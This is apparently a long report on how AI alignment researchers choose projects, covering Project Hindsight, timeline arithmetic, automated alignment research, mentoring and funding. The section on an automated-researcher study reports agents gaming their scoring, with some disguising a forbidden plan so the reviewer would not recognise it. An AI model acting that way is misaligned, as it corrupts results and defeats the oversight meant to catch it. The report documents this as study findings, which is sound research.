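One reason for the small difference may be that many grants don't belong clearly on either side. The political scientist Donald Stokes made this point in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997). He asked separately whether researchers are trying to understand something fundamental and whether they have a use in mind, so a project could do both. People usually place basic and applied research at opposite ends of a line, where a project can become more useful only by becoming less fundamental.

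Niels Bohr wanted to understand the atom and had no use in mind. Thomas Edison wanted electric lighting he could sell and didn't much care about the underlying science. Louis Pasteur wanted both understanding and practical results. To stop drinks from spoiling and people from getting sick, he had to find out what microbes were doing, and that work helped found microbiology. The usual line from basic to applied research would put Pasteur somewhere in the middle, which wrongly implies that he was less curious than Bohr and less practical than Edison.

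A lot of alignment research is at least meant to be like Pasteur's, which sought both understanding and practical use. Someone who studies how a language model represents its own situation may be curious about the answer and also want to catch a model that is only pretending to behave. They don't have to choose between curiosity and purpose, though people who argue about which the field needs more of often assume that researchers do.

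Having a use in mind is too easy a test, because anyone can claim to be doing research like Pasteur's, just as anyone can write a plausible theory of impact.

Isenson thought in his report that aiming at a specific application might matter less to whether research was used than whether the scientist knew what the engineers needed and the engineers knew who was working on it. He didn't think the aim alone was enough to predict use. For example, the people developing microwave tubes for radar had a good idea of how much more power they needed, so they could rule out approaches that would have raised the power, but not by enough.

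An alignment researcher developing a way to monitor AI systems could ask a company for similar figures, such as how much delay and extra cost it would accept and how many false alarms its staff could investigate in a day. Getting the answers might take only an afternoon, and the researcher would learn more from them about the project's chances than from writing another page on why monitoring matters. A researcher in agent foundations would find it much harder to know whom to ask.

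Isenson also found that in 85 percent of cases, successful researchers were given a fundamental problem and came up with a new solution. In less than 5 percent, they were asked to make another person's solution work. This suggests reasoning backward from the catastrophe only as far as a problem that somebody has to solve, then leaving the solution to whoever takes it on, whose curiosity may be useful there. Isenson looked only at successes, though, so we don't know how often people failed after getting the same freedom.

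### What the weapon planners didn't foresee

Weapons developers were bad at listing what they still needed to learn, even though they know what a missile has to do, have built similar ones, and can test the result. Those conditions would seem ideal for working backward.

Before work began on at least three of the systems (the LANCE and BULLPUP missiles and the C-141 cargo plane), the Defense Department received assurances that all the necessary science and technology already existed, but some of it did not. About 41 percent of the events behind LANCE happened after development had started, as did 60 percent of those behind the second version of the Minuteman missile. Isenson's explanation was that engineers judge a new design by extrapolating from designs they know, so they have to guess more when the design is more advanced.

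Alignment researchers are extrapolating much further, to systems unlike any they have worked with. Their reasoning from a catastrophe to a project will probably have missing steps, some of which they will discover only when they try to build something. The reasoning is still worth doing, since LANCE got built and its engineers could hardly have started without a goal. But the likelihood of missing steps suggests keeping some time and money for problems that aren't in the plan.

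Experts were also poor judges of each other's approaches. Isenson studied a sample of important scientific contributions that came from outside the circle of recognised experts. In each case, the researcher's peers knew about the work and disagreed sharply about its merit. The researcher then left the group, found new funding and proved to be right. Isenson concluded that every field should have several sources of funding, although nobody knows how many other researchers left their groups and were wrong.

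Hindsight also has some bearing on whether progress comes from breakthroughs or from many small improvements, a question Ngo and Shah disagreed about when they discussed Newton and Darwin. For most of the weapons, the teams found signs of 100 to 150 contributions since 1945, and they could almost never credit a large part of the improvement to one event or a few. Isenson pointed out that even the transistor would have been little use in a missile's guidance computer if the other components had stayed large and unreliable.

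This fits Shah's view well, but Hindsight's method almost guaranteed it, because comparing a missile with an earlier missile shows how people improve things they already know how to make. Isenson expected a different pattern for the first atomic bomb, where a few very significant events involving Einstein, Fermi and some other physicists seemed to account for most of the achievement. This is roughly Wentworth's distinction between fields that have solved their central problems and fields that haven't, and Hindsight's results can't be used to determine which kind alignment is.

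### From funding programmes to one person's next project

Useful research can take decades to pay off and can do so in places nobody expected. This is the finding that carries over best to alignment, which is unlikely to be an exception.

But unforeseen uses are worth less in alignment than in medicine. Li and colleagues deliberately made no assumptions about where a discovery would be useful, so they could credit a cancer grant with a patent on an AIDS drug. That makes sense for a health agency, which wants to cure both diseases, but alignment researchers need their work to help with one particular problem.

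These studies are also about programmes, and a funder can spread its risk over many more projects than one researcher can. Suppose each project has a 5 percent chance of leading to something important, about the same as a health grant's chance of contributing to a patent on an approved drug. A funder with 1,000 independent projects can expect about 50 successes and hardly needs to care which projects succeed. A researcher who completes ten projects in a career has a 60 percent chance of never having a success. So even if both care only about results, it can be reasonable for the funder to support a lot of undirected work and for the researcher to want a better account of how their own next project would have an impact.

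The averages don't help an individual researcher much. The gap of five percentage points between disease-oriented grants and the others comes from hundreds of thousands of grants, and two projects of the same kind can easily differ by far more. Any specific knowledge about a project, such as whether a company is waiting for the result, should count for more than whether the work is basic or applied.

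Hindsight includes some information about individuals, mainly about whether they changed fields. Only about 4 percent of contributors with a PhD made their contribution in an area their degree wouldn't normally have prepared them for. The share was more than three times as high among those whose highest degree was a master's. The report describes the contributors as conservative people who stayed in the fields they had trained in, often with the same employer. Nearly half of the advances came from what the contributors considered routine assignments.

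This evidence doesn't show that people who change fields do worse, so it is a weak warning to physicists thinking of moving into alignment. We don't know how many people tried to change fields. Perhaps few PhDs left their own area, in which case few could have succeeded outside it. Alignment also has hardly any degrees of its own, so almost everyone in it has come from another field. A more modest lesson is that newcomers should look first for problems where their old training is useful.

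The biggest difference between these historical cases and alignment research is that alignment research has a deadline. Nobody needed the crystal chemists of 1895 to finish in time for the first computers, and the world would have managed if ferrites had arrived ten years later. Much of the case for undirected research depends on being able to wait for results.

The Polaris A-1, the US Navy's submarine-launched missile, was an exception. The first Polaris submarine was at sea by June 1960, five years ahead of the original target date. Isenson's teams found surprisingly little new technology in the missile, probably in part because the schedule left no time for anything slow to develop. Its launch system, for example, came mainly from pre-1945 methods of firing torpedoes. A later version, the A-3, used much more new technology. The Navy could meet its early date because existing technology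 was good enough to build a working missile. Alignment researchers with only a few years left would need existing methods to be good enough for their problem too.

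## How short timelines and automated research change the choice

The engineers who built Polaris knew when the Navy wanted it. Alignment researchers have to guess their deadline, and the guess affects which projects are worth starting. A result reduces the risk only if researchers finish it, developers adopt it, and it changes how they build or run the dangerous systems before those systems are in use. You can write this as

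value = s × V × P(T > d + a)

Here, *s* is the chance that the research succeeds, and *V* is what the result is worth if it comes in time. The project takes *d* years to finish, and developers take another *a* years to adopt the result. *T* is the number of years until the dangerous systems arrive. People who agree about everything else can still disagree about the last term.

### One long project or eight short ones

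Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher can spend eight years on one project or do eight one-year projects in a row. All the projects are equally likely to succeed, and developers take a year to adopt each result, so the first short project takes effect after two years and the long one after nine. One forecaster puts the chance of the dangerous systems arriving at 20 percent in each year that they haven't already arrived. Another puts it at 5 percent.

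| | 20% chance each year | 5% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds of arrival within | 3 years | 13.5 years |
| First one-year project is in time | 64% | 90% |
| Eight-year project is in time | 13% | 63% |
| Short projects the long one must be worth | 20 | 9.6 |

Without a deadline, the long project would only have to be worth more than eight short ones. The second forecaster's deadline raises that threshold to about ten, and the first forecaster's raises it to 20. So if the long project is worth 15 short ones, the second forecaster should start it and the first shouldn't.

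If the researcher finds both forecasters equally believable, the bar is about 11, and the long project beats the eight short ones by roughly 30 percent. But the researcher's median date for the dangerous systems is then about six years away, three years before the long project would take effect, so planning around that date alone would lead the researcher to reject the better option.

The philosopher Toby Ord warns against this mistake in *Broad Timelines* (2026). He points out that even people known for short timelines have very wide forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, gave 2030 as his median date for AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work, but his 80 percent range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. By Ord's reading of the forecast, Kokotajlo gave a 72 percent chance that such AI would arrive after January 2029 and a 24 percent chance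 that it would arrive after January 2037. Work that takes effect in early 2037 would therefore have to be worth three times as much as work that takes effect in early 2029 to have the same expected value, which isn't an absurd requirement.

Other people's forecasts are just as wide or much later. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80 percent range from 3 to 100 years away. He still thought it was likely a decade off in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. At the early end, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might come by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly come by 2030. These forecasts are about different events, so some of the spread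 comes from definitions.

Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have an effect. He sees about a one in five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to have an effect, it is still their best option about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

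The formula leaves out the risk that the technology will change during the wait. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord's essay. An eight-year study of today's models could finish in time but concern a kind of system that nobody builds any more.

### Which arrival dates to plan for

You might also do more good in some of these futures than in others, just as a result can matter more when alignment is moderately hard. Delaney's *What timelines to act on* collects the arguments. If AI comes early, fewer people will have had time to work on safety, so each of them counts for more. You also know more about what the systems will look like. And you can make a new plan if AI comes later than you prepared for, but you can't recover the lost years if it comes earlier.

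On the other hand, people early in their careers will have more influence later, and some work has to happen in a fixed order. Postponing long projects also has a downside, since an eight-year project put off until 2030 finishes in 2038.

Two of Delaney's arguments imply that the timelines you should focus on depend on how likely you think catastrophe is. If you think it is unlikely, much of the remaining danger is probably in futures where AI arrives unusually soon, so you should concentrate on those. If you think it is very likely, most of the futures where humanity survives may be ones where AI arrives late, so you should concentrate on those instead. A pessimist can therefore have good reason to choose a project that takes longer to produce results than the one an optimist would choose.

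Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note by Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill, adds that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. They compare futures in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Early automation increases the risk that a handful of people seize control, while later automation makes it more likely that an authoritarian country leads. Each multiplied guesses at several probabilities, and both found that avoiding takeover was worth most in the 2035 scenario. It was worth 29 percent more there than in the 2027 scenario by Taylor's estimates, and 54 percent more by MacAskill's.

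So lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would do as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Taylor and MacAskill find it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately would achieve the larger reduction, but they think funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because money is hard to spend well in a hurry. They admit that they could easily have reached a different ranking on another day. They also leave out how likely each scenario is. If you think the 2035 scenario is three times as likely as the 2027 one, the required reduction in the 2027 scenario rises to about 4 to 4.5 points.

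The best kind of work also changes as the deadline approaches. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that specific technical research could easily be worth less than a tenth as much then as later, since people might be working on the wrong risk or lack tools not yet built. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on choosing a direction, gaining skills and recruiting people. At the time, surveyed experts gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade has passed, and his argument now favours more direct research, because researchers can see the systems more clearly and recruits have less time to become useful. He made an exception for research with many stages that must be done in order, which people may need to start early even if they don't yet know how it will end.

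### Handing over unfinished work

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that a project can be valuable even if it misses the deadline, which this report has so far assumed would make it worthless. If AI systems soon become capable of research, they could finish an agenda that would have taken people decades. Even a very incomplete agenda would let people tell those systems what to work on, instead of relying on the systems' own judgement. The essay focuses on agent foundations and decision theory, since work such as AI control is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

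One commenter disagreed, and thought short timelines probably make such research about ten times less useful. Even then, a long project may be the better choice. Suppose the eight-year project keeps a tenth of its value if the deadline comes first. On the 20 percent forecast, it then has to be worth only 12 short projects instead of 20. The project worth 15 short ones passes that threshold, so even the forecaster who expects AI soonest should prefer it.

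This assumes that AI systems can do research for a while before they become dangerous, and that people can trust what they produce. Another reader said that an AI system you would want to assist you is misaligned and untrustworthy. A misguided agenda could also do harm by directing a lot of automated effort at the wrong research. The commenter who proposed the tenfold discount wondered whether theorists simply like an argument that lets them keep doing theory.

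Somebody also has to decide to use the agenda. One commenter expected the leaders of AI companies to decide, in which case a theorist should put much more effort into being credible and having a theory of change that others accept. A second answered that no company keeps its lead for long, so outside researchers can use nearly the best models for whatever they like. The first replied that companies would keep most of their computing power for their own research. A theorist can't settle this argument, but writing the agenda so that a stranger could continue it would help in either case.

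### What automated researchers can do now

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested this kind of automation on ten known problems, including deception, agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It could then train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read one another's results and continued for up to 48 hours.

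A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The researchers combined these shares using the geometric mean, which multiplies them together, so a method that left even one benchmark unimproved scored zero overall. They also threw out methods that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

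On all ten problems, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods they chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and together they covered seven of the problems. The agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

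This comparison favours the agents. They could revise their methods and the people couldn't, and the winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents didn't have much to beat. But the agents are cheap to run. Each costs about $4 an hour in model use, so five running for 48 hours cost under $1,000, not counting the chips, while one researcher paid $150 an hour costs $1,200 for eight hours.

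Chen and colleagues also gave 30 new runs a human idea to start from and compared them with 30 runs that chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 percent on an automated audit, while the released version scored 72 percent after Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was working directly on the ten failures the audit measured, so the close scores don't mean its data nearly matched the full training in other respects.

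A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. Most often, an agent resubmitted the same method hoping to get a better score by luck, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan so the reviewer would not recognize it. The study's original title was *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title is better because it drops "reliably" and limits the claim to problems that people already know how to measure.

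### Projects that gain and lose value

If you were planning to spend a year inventing training methods for a problem with good benchmarks, these results are a reason to choose something else. They also weaken the case for other work that is mostly engineering. A commenter on the essay about long-horizon research suggested putting off such projects until engineering takes much less work. Suppose a project would take you 12 months now, or two months with tools you expect in six months. If you wait and the tools arrive on time, you finish in eight months. If they take 18 months, you finish in 20, and the deadline may have passed.

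David Demitri Africa, who also works on alignment, has tried to project when AI research tools will arrive. In his moderate case, AI systems can do week-long tasks by mid-2027, so people could hand over open-ended experimental work within a field, but not a whole research cycle. In his aggressive case, researchers spend most or all of their time managing AI systems by then.

*Alignment is not solved* gives a reason to expect large gains even if AI systems never develop good research taste. Decisions that need taste take up only a small fraction of the time the writer's team spends on alignment research, so automating the engineering would let the same people do far more. The models could also try many things and keep what works. Chen and colleagues' agents did roughly this, and they succeeded because they had a good way to tell which attempts worked. When the agents optimised for only one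 benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests.

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* (Jan Wehner, January 2026) tries to predict where AI will speed up research first. It rates five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is and whether a shortage of computing power holds the work back. Areas that are easier to speed up score higher. Safety averaged 5.21 and capabilities 6.45. Alignment theory scored lowest of the ten areas, at 4.04.

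Wehner spent about a week on this and averaged his own ratings with those of three chatbots, so the exact scores don't mean much. But the ordering is fairly robust to changes in the weight he gives computing power. Needing less of it is safety's biggest advantage, and that weight would have to more than double for safety's overall score to match. Safety's biggest disadvantage is feedback, where it averages 3.4 against 7.5. Chen and colleagues' results fit this, because they chose safety problems with unusually clear feedback and the agents did well.

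Projects that turn a vague worry into something an automated researcher can measure become more valuable. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that takes a few examples of a newly discovered failure and produces a realistic test for it. Wehner recommends creating benchmarks and writing detailed research proposals for AI systems to carry out. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is excited about agents that use interpretability tools, and wants to invest in them now in case capabilities research speeds up. All of this has to come before the automated work it supports, so it has an earlier deadline than most alignment research.

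Checking research also becomes more valuable, especially where there is no benchmark. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. Developers would then build the next system wrongly believing that it was aligned. The paper sets aside sabotage by the AI systems doing the research, and cases where nobody finds a solution, in which people at least know that they have failed. On tasks with no clear test of success, more automated output could make people more confident without making them safer. A way to catch the unnoticed errors would improve all the automated research that follows.

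### When everyone hurries

A short deadline also pushes people toward the same few projects. Ord thinks the world does too little to prepare for AI arriving soon. He also thinks the people already working on the problem may be doing too much of this relative to other work, though he finds it hard to be sure. If he is right, neglect is a reason for them to prepare for later arrival instead. A researcher who joins the field because early arrival is neglected may find that most of their colleagues joined for the same reason, and that hardly anyone is doing work that takes five years.

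Automated researchers also tend to choose similar methods. In Chen and colleagues' study, 98 percent of the methods for reducing flattery had the model learn from its own corrected answers, an approach that builds on earlier published work. On power seeking, 95 percent used one family of training methods. If thousands of agents follow the existing literature like this, a person who raises a question outside it may contribute more than one who works within it.

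The study is mixed evidence for this view. Crowding didn't seem to hurt the agents' scores, and starting from a human idea didn't help. When the researchers accepted only methods that an AI judge rated as novel, the agents' winning methods scored higher on novelty than the human ideas. In open-ended audits, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on flattery. So people may not be needed to come up with unusual methods. But the researchers had already chosen which problems to solve and how to measure them, so they didn't test whether people are better at choosing the question.

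Cheap execution also weakens one of Perez's reasons for starting from what can be done now. If agents can carry out promising ideas for a few dollars an hour, the shortage of people to do that work matters less, and good questions and trustworthy checks become relatively scarcer. Researchers can also afford to try more unusual questions before judging whether they are worthwhile. This works only when researchers can recognise a good answer, which is least likely for the theoretical questions that rank last in Wehner's ratings.

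## Who should judge impact: researchers, mentors or funders

Researchers who crowd into the same few projects may each have judged those projects correctly. Even the best direction in the field can be the wrong choice for the next person if too many people already work on it.

Suppose the first researcher on direction A adds 12 units of value, the second adds half as much, the third a third as much, and so on. Direction B follows the same pattern but starts at 6. (The numbers are invented.)

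| Researcher to join | Value added on A | Value added on B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 |
| Second | 6 | 3 |
| Third | 4 | 2 |
| Fourth | 3 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Sixth | 2 | 1 |

With equal numbers of people, A is always worth twice as much as B. But if five people already work on A and one on B, the next researcher adds 2 units by joining A and 3 by joining B. If nine people all choose A because it is the better direction, they produce about 34 units, while six on A and three on B would produce about 40.

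MATS, a fellowship that pairs new alignment researchers with senior mentors, reasons similarly when it can't afford all the scholars its mentors want. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the programme might give an experienced mentor four scholars before giving a newer mentor one, but it might also give a newer mentor a first scholar before giving an experienced mentor an eighth. A mentor's value also depends on who else is in the programme, since some agendas overlap and others depend on each other. MATS therefore aims for a "diverse portfolio of research bets".

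People also differ in what they are good at. Suppose directions A and B each have room for one more person. Ana would add 10 on A or 9 on B, while Ben would add 6 on A or 2 on B. Ana is better at both and does her best work on A, but together they add 15 if she takes B and Ben takes A, compared with 12 if they swap. Her comparative advantage is in B, because she gives up only 1 by working there, while Ben would give up 4.

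Google DeepMind's interpretability team advises researchers to follow their comparative advantage and says they know their own situation best. Ana knows her own skills best, but she can't tell which choice is right without knowing about Ben. A funder who reads both applications might be able to tell, but will know less about each of them than they do about themselves.

### Is there too much curiosity-driven research?

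The DeepMind team thinks too many researchers already choose curiosity-driven work because it appeals to them, though its own members disagree about how much of it the field should do. The work's appeal could explain an excess, but doesn't show that there is one. Employers and funders may push people the other way. Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Its favourite topics included practical applications of methods that look inside models. It set a high bar for conceptual work on AI risk and for "new moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, so this money would have been harder to get for open-ended theory.

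The available counts of how many people do each kind of work are only a rough starting point. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) puts that area at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers, the same range as the review's catch-all category for other interpretability. The people listed there include Anthropic's chief executive and the philosopher David Chalmers, so the category's boundaries must be quite loose.

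You couldn't work out what one more person would add even from exact numbers. A funder could estimate this better by comparing the best practical proposals it rejected with the weakest curiosity-driven ones it accepted. If the rejected proposals looked more valuable, that would support the team's claim. But people who trust curiosity would probably judge the proposals' value differently from people who don't.

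Ngo sees the opposite imbalance, but he and the team could both be right. The team mainly addresses interpretability researchers, while Ngo also counts people who write safety cases or test models for dangerous capabilities. Interpretability might have too many people following their curiosity even if the field as a whole has too few. In that case, a curious interpretability researcher might do more good by moving to a neglected area of theory than by becoming more pragmatic.

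### When to defer to a mentor

Beginners are poorly equipped to judge a project's impact. Shah has a low opinion of new students' project ideas, which is one reason to let a mentor choose, and some students agree with him. One MATS scholar said they would have done far less valuable work without their mentor's advice on research directions. Mentors in that cohort most often shaped their scholars' projects, and some assigned topics or offered a list. On the MATS website, one Google DeepMind mentor tells applicants not to expect to work on their own research idea.

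Students who defer to the same mentor share the mentor's mistakes. Suppose ten students must choose between two directions, only one of which will turn out to be useful. The mentor picks the right one 70 percent of the time, and a student judging alone picks it 60 percent of the time. Each student is therefore more likely to be right by deferring. But if they all defer, there is a 30 percent chance that nobody works on the useful direction, compared with about one in 10,000 if they judge independently. If the value of each extra researcher falls as it did in the table, the ten students achieve about 18 percent more on average by ignoring the mentor.

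This depends on the students being nearly as good as the mentor at choosing directions. If they could only guess among ten directions while the mentor was still right 70 percent of the time, they would achieve about two and a half times as much by deferring to the mentor. The students' choices also wouldn't be independent if they had all read the same blog posts.

A field can get some of both benefits if students defer to their own mentors and the mentors disagree with one another, but only if whoever picks the mentors allows for disagreement. MATS asks what "trusted experts" think of a potential mentor, though it also considers whether the mentor's agenda could lead to a new paradigm. How many scholars MATS can take depends partly on how much funders like the mentors. When deciding who can stay for an extension, MATS counts an outside grant as an external evaluation of the scholar's research.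 According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, staff at that funder now mentor fellows. They probably have useful knowledge, but approval from a mentor, a programme and a funder means less if all three rely on the same few people's opinions.

Selecting applicants can narrow the range of views further. In 2026, MATS asked applicants to rank AI risks and scored how closely their answers matched a reference ordering. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS data that isn't on the programme's website, reports that 15.1 percent of applicants in the top fifth of scores made at least one mentor's or team's shortlist, compared with 3.8 percent in the bottom fifth.

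Most of this gap arose because low scorers tended to drop out earlier. They may have known less about AI safety, so the figures don't show that MATS turned people away for disagreeing. But the analysis recommends keeping the question as a low-effort screen, and a programme that screens this way will admit fewer people who would notice if the reference ordering was wrong.

### Why interpretability stayed so popular

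Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, thinks the field has already made a shared mistake of this kind. Commenting on the DeepMind team's post about its change of direction, he said the community should reflect on its "genius worship culture". He was referring to Chris Olah, an interpretability pioneer whom he called a close friend of the field's inner circle. The approach had been dominant for years, and Hendrycks thought the disappointing outcome was entirely foreseeable. Before that, he had left interpretability out of a survey of unsolved safety problems because he was sceptical of it.

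That counts in his favour, though how much depends on how his other predictions turned out. It doesn't show that deference kept interpretability popular. The area may instead have stayed popular because it had mentors willing to teach a lot of people. In winter 2023–24, 52 percent of MATS presentations featured interpretability. Nanda put 30 people through a month of training and took ten of them into a research phase that had 63 scholars in total. A mentor who teaches on that scale will make his area larger even if nobody defers to its founders.

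The DeepMind team also admits that interpretability researchers, itself included, are biased toward fancy and intellectually satisfying techniques. Someone with that taste could choose the area without deferring to anybody. Anyone who wanted to check the reasoning could have done so, because sceptics had been making their case in public for years. Nanda listed the arguments for interpretability in 2022, and a later essay rejected most of them.

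The outcome is also less clear than Hendrycks suggests. The team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal, but reports useful partial successes and doesn't rule out that the more ambitious work would succeed with more time. Other institutions had started to adjust before the team announced its change in December 2025. MATS planned to reduce interpretability's share after its winter 2023–24 programme. Open Philanthropy noted in its 2025 call that interpretability had rarely beaten methods that don't look inside the model, and asked for alternatives to sparse autoencoders. The field could correct itself, but Hendrycks has a point that it was slow. It might have moved sooner if more of the people choosing mentors and grants had shared his doubts.

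### What institutions ask for

Programmes and funders now routinely ask for a theory of impact, though they differ in how much of it they expect the researcher to supply. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024) requires scholars to spend an estimated five to eight hours writing two to five pages on the danger they want to reduce, how the project would reduce it, and what they will do. The theory of change is worth 40 of the 100 points, and scholars earn some of these by stating their key assumptions, how the project could fail, and whether anyone could misuse the results. In the winter 2023–24 programme, ten former scholars graded the plans, but the mentor's assessment remained the main basis for deciding who could continue.

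UK AISI initially asked for much less from applicants to its Alignment Project. They had 500 words for the problem and their solution, 500 for deliverables and a timeline, and 200 for the budget. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver. The theory of impact belongs mostly under actionability, where applicants describe "pathways for impact", such as how their findings will reach people who can use them. They don't have to reason all the way back from a catastrophe, because UK AISI did much of that when it chose its research priorities. UK AISI also asks for projects that go beyond incremental improvements, which seems unwise if Shah is right that most progress is incremental.

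UK AISI received more than 800 applications, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants sharpen their theories of change before expert reviewers assessed the full proposals. According to UK AISI's *How to apply*, each shortlisted applicant has four weeks with a research sponsor, and a panel independent of the sponsors then assesses the proposal. This separation matters because a sponsor who has spent a month improving a proposal may struggle to see its remaining flaws.

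Open Philanthropy did most of the reasoning about impact itself. It chose 21 research areas, described the dangers that worried it, and at first asked applicants for only 300 words. It said it might later ask them to connect their work to those dangers. This suits a machine learning researcher who has never thought about AI takeover. But Open Philanthropy admits that its list is biased toward areas its evaluators know, and applicants with ideas outside the list had the same 300 words to explain why those ideas mattered.

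In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences asks whether there is "a plausible argument" that a successful project would meaningfully reduce the risks from frontier AI. Its staff and external reviewers decide. Since plausible arguments are easy to produce, the result depends heavily on how closely the reviewers question them.

### Do required stories become grant-writing exercises?

The research plans that scholars write at MATS are partly meant to persuade funders. MATS designed the plan to resemble an application to the Long-Term Future Fund, which pays for many scholars' later work, and it wants scholars to learn to explain their research "persuasively and tactfully". Many scholars in the winter 2023–24 programme reused parts of their plans in grant applications. According to MATS's *Program Overview*, scholars write the plan about a month into the programme. Most of them will have started a project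 by then, so they are more likely to be defending their choice of project than making it.

*Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, another unsigned analysis of MATS data, finds that plan scores had little relation to mentors' ratings. The correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.23 for 72 people in one cohort, 0.11 for 98 in the next and 0.06 for 86 in the one after that. The apparent decline could easily be chance with groups this small, and MATS changed its scoring rules between cohorts. Correlations between plan scores and later publications were all between −0.04 and 0.08.

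These figures could mean that graders reward good writing, or that the plans measure something real that mentors weren't rating. Mentors mostly judge how well someone does research, and a scholar can carry out an unimportant project very well. *MATS fellow selection* (2026), the overview of these analyses, also finds that mentors' separate ratings mostly reflect one overall impression. Nobody has checked whether the assumptions in the plans turned out to be true, which is what matters.

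The argument for writing theories down is that you can't check an assumption nobody has stated. For example, the Shallow Review's one-sentence theory of change for pragmatic interpretability relies on new monitoring and control tools but doesn't explain why AI companies would use them. The DeepMind team had the same worry about its own fine-tuning method. You can spot this gap in seconds because the sentence is short and explicit. If the reasoning were unwritten, you would have to interview the researchers to find the gap.

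But an applicant who needs the money has a reason to hide a gap like that. MATS tries to counter this by giving points for admitting uncertainty, though applicants can learn to admit only harmless uncertainties. A funder could instead ask applicants which assumption is most likely to be false and what early result would show it, then revisit the answer later. UK AISI already pays grantees monthly in arrears as they report on milestones, and requires a final report on the project's overall impact. It could use those reports to ask whether the assumption held, and promise not to penalise anyone who reports that it didn't.
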